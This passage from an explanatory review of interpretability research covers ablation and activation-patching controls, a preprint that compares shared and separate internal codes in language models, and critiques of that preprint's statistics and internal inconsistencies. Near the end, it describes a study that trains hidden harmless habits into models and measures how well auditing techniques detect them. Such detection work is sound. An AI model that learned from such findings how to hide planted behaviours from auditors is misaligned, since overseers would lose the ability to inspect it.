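- **Ablation reversal.** After the ablation, putting the head's original activation back repairs the damage in the same prompt.
- **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the activation to a prompt that asks for another operation changes the answer to match the donor's operation.

A search for the five heads that ranked highest on the selectivity score from the removal section gave a clean result in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task family, including factual questions. No head was in the top five for two families in the same model. This lack of overlap isn't good evidence against shared heads, because the score gives a low rank to a head that several families need.

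The probes identified the task family with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well as the selected heads, so decodability did little to distinguish the selected heads.

Clock arithmetic in Qwen looked especially promising. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family was 0.486 nats. For the leading head alone, restoring its activation at the prompt's token positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 6%. The head therefore seems to matter while the model processes the question, which is when we would expect it to select an operation.

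Quirke then took the head's activation from a donor prompt that asked for a time to be added and put it into a matched base prompt that asked for a subtraction. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209. It rose more, by 1.338, when the donor and base prompts asked for the same operation, and the log-probability of wrong answers in a similar format also rose. The activation had carried over something broad about the donor prompt, and nothing in the result was specific to addition. Without these controls, the first increase could have been mistaken for a transfer of addition.

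This is unsurprising because the head is in the first layer, where heads have access to little more than the words of the prompt and their order.

Each control in the study keeps a different possible cause of the effect in place:

| Control | What it holds constant | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Donor and base ask for the same operation, but the wording or context differs | The donor's answer rises as much as in the real test, so the effect doesn't depend on a change of operation |
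| Same answer | Donor and base have the same answer but ask for different operations | The scores move as much as in the real test, so the effect may follow the answer |
| Same prompt | The base receives its own original activation | Any sizable change, which means that the patching procedure is disturbing the model |
| Matched random edit | The size of the change, but not its content | A similar effect, which suggests a general disturbance |

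In the country example, the same-computation control uses a donor prompt that identifies France by another clue, such as the Seine. Inserting its code should leave the answers "Paris" and "French" unchanged. The same-answer control can use Germany and Austria. If a code taken from a language prompt about Austria carries the country, inserting it should change the answer for France's capital to Vienna. A code for only the answer "German" can't distinguish Vienna from Berlin, because German is the main language of both countries.

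The other models gave similar results. Restoration at the prompt's positions repaired nearly all the damage for several heads, yet their activations had almost no effect in a new prompt or affected it no more than the controls did:

| Model and task | Share of damage repaired | Change in the donor answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 (same-computation control: +1.338) |
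| Llama, number properties | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

None of the representative heads and head sets that Quirke tested passed the transfer test, but only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family received the full set of transfer controls. Each family had 25 items in fixed templates, and not all of the transfer results for the heads have confidence intervals. The necessity test also relied on zeroing, so some of the damage may come from activations outside their normal range.

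### What a failed transfer can show

A failed transfer means little unless the same method can detect a state that is known to be transferable. Quirke ran two positive controls to check this. The first used a function vector, a direction that represents a task and is computed by averaging activations over worked examples. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but this control doesn't show that it can override an existing one, which the transfer tests required.

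For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer to add and subtract modulo 10. All three training runs, each with a different random seed, learned both operations perfectly, but only one formed a strong, compact state in the residual stream that could transfer the operation. In that network, editing the state raised the rate at which the network gave the other operation's answer from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random edit of the same size.

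So the method can override an instruction in at least one network. But the successful edit acted on the residual stream, while the main tests moved the outputs of attention heads. One small network is also weak evidence about how a large model stores an operation. The other two networks solved the task perfectly without a strong state of this kind, so a failed transfer doesn't show that a model lacks the operation.

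A further test looked for a transferable operation in Qwen on problems of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. A probe could easily distinguish addition from subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials each way. Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 0.109

so the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%. The same test on (*a* ± *b*) + *c* gave the same result. In the multiplication problems, the edit had a substantial effect on the model in only one direction, which makes the null result in the other direction much weaker. Nor was there a positive control at the same layer.

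A transfer can fail even if several roles share a code. The code may be spread over many heads, so that transferring the output of only one changes too little. The original information may still reach the lookup by another path and outweigh the inserted value. The code may also depend on its context. For example, a model could encode France as "the winner in this clue" and use that code for both the capital and language lookups, but be unable to use it in a prompt without the clue. A failed transfer is evidence against a shared code only to the extent that a comparable positive control works in the same layer, at the same strength and against the same competing information.

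### Mattering to a behavior and having a role in it

Even a well-controlled removal shows only that the model's performance depends on a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this causal relevance from a causal role, the particular operation the component performs. It gives an example from research on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a brain region makes the bird's song break down at once, but after permanent destruction of the same region the song also suffers and then recovers.

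The sudden silencing shows that the region can affect singing, but not that it performs a step singing requires, because the abrupt loss of its signals also disrupts the circuits that receive them. Hu and colleagues compare this with self-repair in language models, where the effect of an ablation reflects both the missing component and the response of the rest of the system. The comparison is loose, because the bird has time to recover after the injury, whereas a language model compensates within a single run without any change to its weights. But it explains why the size of the damage doesn't reliably indicate what a component does.

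One recommended way to support a claim about a representation's role is to state the proposed operation in advance and derive predictions that another explanation wouldn't share. These predictions should cover where and when an intervention takes effect, which later quantities it changes and how, and which it leaves unchanged.

The France code might carry the country's identity to the capital and language lookups. Or it might only provide background activity that the lookups need to work, while the country's identity reaches them by another path. Under either explanation, removing the code damages both lookups and restoring its original value repairs them.

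Restoring Japan's value instead of France's would distinguish the two explanations. If the code represents the country, the model should answer "Tokyo" and "Japanese", and it should still answer "Russia" for the host of the 2018 tournament. If the code only keeps the lookups working, the model should go back to answering "Paris" and "French", just as it would with France's value.

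## Comparing one shared code with separate copies

Each intervention tests one prediction, and a network with separate copies can pass some of these tests. Researchers can also build a model of each hypothesis, fit all the models to the same data, and see which accounts for it best. Ma and colleagues did this in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, a preprint from July 2026, with the four hypotheses introduced at the start: one shared code, separate copies (Local), a mixture, and distributed content. In programming, an API is an interface through which many programs use the same service.

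### Storing the state before choosing the question

If a model reads the question before the country, it could fit its encoding of the country to that question. Ma and colleagues avoid this with a design they call forked futures. A generator produces a situation and a text that describes it without hinting at the question to come. They run the language model on this text and store its activation at one layer and position. They wait until then to choose the operations, such as querying, comparing, verifying or inverting something in the situation. In the France example, they would store the activation once after the World Cup clue and then continue with each ending.

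The main comparison covers three families of situations: relations between objects, the contents of a program's memory, and premises and rules for a proof. In each family, the experimenters use 16 operations to fit the hypotheses and hold back four others for testing.

Two states can give the same answer now and different answers later. Here is an invented pair of program states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
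|---|---|---|
| Memory | A = 3, B = 5 | A = 3, B = 7 |
| Report A | 3 | 3 |
| Add 1 to A, then report A | 4 | 4 |
| Copy B into A, then report A | 5 | 7 |

A probe for the current value of A would not distinguish the two states, and neither would an experimenter who tried only the first two operations. The third operation shows that the model has to distinguish them. The dataset contains pairs of this kind, and it also contains different wordings of the same situation, which should lead to the same later answers.

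Whether two states are equivalent therefore depends on the set of operations. If the memory also held a value C that no operation read, states that differed only in C would be equivalent.

### The future signature and its distortion

For a stored state *h* and an operation *k*, write the model's probabilities for its possible responses *y* as

*σ*ₖ(*h*) = *p*(*y* | *h*, *k*)

The future signature of *h* is the collection of these distributions over all sampled operations. Each hypothesis supplies an encoder that compresses *h* into a code of 64 numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximate state *ĥ* from the code. The future-signature distortion measures how much the rebuilt state changes the responses:

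FSD(*h*, *ĥ*) = average over *k* of JS(*σ*ₖ(*h*), *σ*ₖ(*ĥ*))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* with the midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, it is

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

It equals 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no response in common.

### Description length as a score

Ma and colleagues represent each of the four hypotheses with a different encoder design. Shared has one encoder for every operation. Local has six, one for each type of operation. Mixture has four components and a gate that selects among them based on the operation. Distributed spreads the content over sixteen components.

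The score is a description length, the cost of recording the language model's responses with the help of an encoder's predictions. A response that the encoder predicts with probability *p* costs −ln *p* nats, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The experimenters divide the data into 20 blocks. They record the first without any learned predictions, and each later block *b* with an encoder that they have fitted only to the blocks before it:

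*L* = *L*₀(block 1) + Σ over later blocks *b* of Σ −ln *p*(signature | *h*, *k*; fitted to blocks before *b*)

The inner sum runs over the examples in the block. Learning quickly improves an encoder's score, as does predicting well in the end. If all operations need the same content, a shared encoder can learn to extract it for one operation and reuse what it learned for the next, while separate encoders must each learn to extract it. The score also includes penalties for an encoder's parameters, its number of dimensions and its gates.

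The gain of the shared hypothesis is its advantage over the best rival:

gain = min(*L*(Local), *L*(Mixture), *L*(Distributed)) − *L*(Shared)

A positive gain is evidence for sharing only if distortion stays below a limit for every family. Otherwise, an encoder could shorten its description by discarding content.

### The gains in two language models

On held-out operations, Shared had the shortest description in both models that Ma and colleagues examined in detail:

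| Hypothesis | Qwen2.5-1.5B: length | Qwen2.5-1.5B: distortion | Llama-3-8B: length | Llama-3-8B: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

Shared's gain over Local is 0.216 nats for Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 0.294 nats for Llama (0.208 to 0.391). If these gains are averages per signature, Shared gave the observed responses about 1.24 and 1.34 times as much probability as Local did, on a geometric average. The four hypotheses kept the same order on new combinations of operations. They also kept it when the experimenters left a whole family of situations out of the fit, although the gain over Local shrank to 0.184 and 0.271 nats. Shared also beat Local in four other language models, but the experimenters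 didn't run the full set of interventions on them.

Within a given model, distortion differs only slightly between the hypotheses, by at most 0.011. Ma and colleagues therefore claim only that sharing is more economical, not that it preserves more information.

They pay less attention to how high the distortion is for all four encoders. If the model is certain of an answer and the rebuilt state gives that answer a probability of only 30%, the divergence is 0.342 with natural logarithms, which is almost the same as the average for Shared on Qwen. All four encoders seem to lose much of what determines the model's responses. One possible reason is that each encoder receives the activation from a single position, while the model can attend to the whole text when it answers.

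### Why a shorter description is weak evidence of reuse

The experimenters train the encoders on the network's activations, and a shared encoder can give the shortest description even if the network itself keeps separate copies. These copies agree on ordinary prompts, so an encoder that reads only the capital lookup's copy of France can also predict the language. The second copy adds nothing to its predictions, so it needs to encode France only once. Shared would then beat Local even though the network's two lookups read different codes.

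Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an outside encoder can produce a code by compressing content that the network reads from several places. They rely on interventions to show that the network uses the code.

The comparison may also be unfair to Local, depending on how its parameters were counted. Shared and Local each have about 98,000 parameters on Qwen, which is the size of one linear map from Qwen's 1,536-number activation to a 64-number code. Six such maps would need about 590,000. If 98,000 counts only one of Local's six encoders, Local has many more parameters to learn from the same data. That would be a fair disadvantage, since separate copies do have to be learned separately. If it counts all six, each of Local's codes has only about eleven dimensions, which puts Local at a disadvantage unrelated to the hypothesis.

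### Transplants between situations

To test whether the code can control later answers, the experimenters took it from a donor situation and inserted it at the matching place in a base situation, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They scored three outcomes:

- **Target correctness:** the answer to the later operation changes to match the donor's situation.
- **Locality:** answers about other parts of the base situation stay the same.
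- **Copy preservation:** one minus the rate at which names or values from the donor's text turn up in the output. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the model can still copy.

The composite is the average of the three. The last three columns give the composite for different donors:

| Hypothesis | Target | Locality | Copy preservation | Composite | Same-family donor | Other-family donor | Matched random donor |
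|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Local | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Mixture | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Distributed | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Shared leads on every measure. Edits of the same strength from a random donor do much worse, so the content of the inserted code matters. The composite is hard to interpret, though, because an edit that did nothing would score 0 for the target and 1 for each of the other two, averaging 0.67, which is higher than Mixture's composite and close to Local's. The share of transplants that meet all three conditions would be more informative.

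Ma and colleagues also break down transplant success by role, using one matrix for each of three kinds of operation, which they call map, compose and reduce. Each row is the role from which they took the donor's code, and each column is the role of the later computation that received it. Success is about 0.81 to 0.88 on the diagonal, where the two roles match, and mostly between 0.00 and 0.06 elsewhere.

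Ma and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the code is specific, since a general disturbance would have affected every column. But such specificity can count against reuse. If a code for France taken from the capital role changed only capitals, separate copies would be the natural explanation.

What the low values show depends on the meaning of "role". In the study's examples, a role is often a place in the situation, such as one slot in a program's memory. On that reading, the low values show only that a number meant for A doesn't end up in B, which any good code should achieve. A matrix that tested reuse would have one row for a single donor code and a column for each operation that reads it. High values across the whole row would support sharing.

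### Blocked paths and removed dimensions

Blocking gives more direct evidence that the network uses the code. The mediated fraction (defined in the section on blocking routes) averaged 0.749 on 25 candidate paths from the layers that write the code to those that read it, and 0.150 on 25 control paths. The controls matched the candidates in several respects, including the distance between layers and how easily an edit there changes the output. A test with several readers is more relevant to reuse, and it gave fractions of 0.714 for candidates and 0.138 for controls.

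Ma and colleagues measured necessity by removing a growing share of the code. Performance fell steadily, while removing random, neighboring or shuffled directions did much less damage. They also measured whether restoring the code repaired the damage, and got 0.683 on the candidate paths and 0.121 on the controls. Based on these results, they call the code selectively necessary, meaning that it matters more than other directions do. They do not mean that removing it damages some roles and spares others.

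They also compared the recovered code with the J-space at layer 19 of Qwen. Transplants along the two scored about the same, roughly 80 and 82, compared with 62 for sparse autoencoder features and 41 for random directions. Similar scores don't show that the code and the J-space consist of the same directions.

### Signs of an unfinished preprint

The supplement contains passages that read like drafting notes. One is a reminder to replace shortened checksums for the model files before release, and another is advice to reviewers on how to describe the results. The supplement gives the scores in the J-space comparison as approximate values read from the study's own plot.

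Some of the paper's statements also conflict with its numbers. The text describes transplants between families as "near random", but their composite for Shared is 0.78, compared with 0.53 for random donors. The supplement attributes small mismatches in the composites to rounding, which can't explain all of them. Distributed's three scores are 0.48, 0.52 and 0.42. Even if each had been rounded up as far as possible, their average would be at least 0.468, but the table has 0.46. These errors are small, but they make it harder to trust the numbers that a reader can't check. An independent replication from released code would be worth more than further analyses of the same data.

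### Testing the method on networks with known wiring

A method for choosing among the four hypotheses should give the right answer when the answer is known. Ma and colleagues trained 16 small transformers, each with six layers, and built the wiring into them. In four networks all content had to pass through one bottleneck, in four each route had its own channel, and the other eight had mixed or distributed wiring. The method then classified each network without access to its label:

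| Built-in wiring | Identified correctly | Mistaken for another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 of 4 | None |
| Local | 2 of 4 | One for Shared, one for Mixture |
| Mixture | 4 of 4 | None |
| Distributed | 4 of 4 | None |

The test identified 14 of 16 networks correctly. Both mistakes were on networks with separate copies, and it recognized only two of those four. It labeled one of the 12 networks without a shared code "Shared", a false-positive rate of 8.3%. Ma and colleagues had set a limit of 5% and report that they missed it. With 12 networks, only a result with no false positives could have met that limit, and the 95% confidence interval for one error in 12 runs from about 0.2% to 38%.

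Despite its overall accuracy of 87.5%, the method has a weakness in the comparison that matters most, between Shared and Local, which was the closest rival to Shared in both language models. The method labeled all four shared networks as shared, but also one of the four with separate copies. If the two hypotheses began at even odds, the label "Shared" would therefore raise the odds in favor of Shared to only about 4 to 1, an estimate based on eight networks.

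A test can be easier to interpret if each hypothesis predicts a different answer from the same swap. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built such a test for networks whose modules exchange messages. One module knows who holds each object, and another knows where each person is. The base input places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor input places Bill in the kitchen with the football. The experimenters insert the first module's message from the donor run and ask where the football is:

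| What the second module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on an answer that the message already contains | Kitchen |
| Looks up the person named in the message in its own memory | Hospital |

A standard swap often can't distinguish the last two cases, because both give the same word. The distinction matters for reuse because "Bill" could help answer several questions, while a finished answer such as "kitchen" serves one. He and Wu trained four reference networks, two that could only pass on an answer and two that had to look one up. The swap gave the predicted answer in all 4,096 trials.

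They then applied the test to a small language model, with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules communicate only through a common channel. When three modules with different knowledge received the same message, all three gave their own correct combined answer in 84.0% of cases, as expected if they shared one code. The inference is unusually clean because the modules have no other way to exchange information, whereas an ordinary transformer has many. The reference networks also differ from each other more sharply than a shared code differs from two copies that always agree.

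### How training changes the test networks

Training can make networks differ internally even when they behave alike. He and Wu compared two models that differed only in their training data. One passed on a finished answer and the other looked it up, but accuracy, ablation and a standard swap gave the same result for both.

The architecture can have a similar effect. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* describes toy transformers trained on data in which several invented languages express the same functions. The experimenters began with a prompt that specified neither a function nor a language. They then added one edit for the function, estimated only from other languages, and one for the language, estimated only from other functions. Together, the edits produced the right output in 99% of trials in transformers that could attend to only the last eight tokens,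 but in only 9% in transformers with unrestricted attention, which predicted the data equally well.

That failure doesn't show that the second group kept separate copies. When the experimenters hid the description after the model had read it, even the model's unedited state supported the right output in only 8% of trials. A transformer that can attend to the description has little need to store the description's content at a later position. Forked futures, which also stores the state at one position, could miss a shared code for the same reason.

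Larger test models provide more evidence that training matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, into language models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often under each method. Then they tried to detect the habits with four techniques, including the J-lens.

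The results varied widely with the training method, and the methods ranked differently for different habits. One technique used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the correct habit in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models, but in only 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's outputs. Szablewski and colleagues tried changing the order of the training data for only one habit, and it made little difference, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap.

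They measured how easily a planted habit can be found, which is a different task from classifying wiring, but their result still limits what we can conclude from Ma and colleagues' 16 networks. Those networks were all the same size and trained for the same 3,000 steps, on data designed to produce separable mechanisms. A stronger calibration would train each kind of wiring with several objectives and datasets, match the networks on accuracy, and report the error rate for each training recipe. Most of the new networks should have either one shared code or separate copies that agree on every ordinary input, because these two are the hardest for the method to distinguish.
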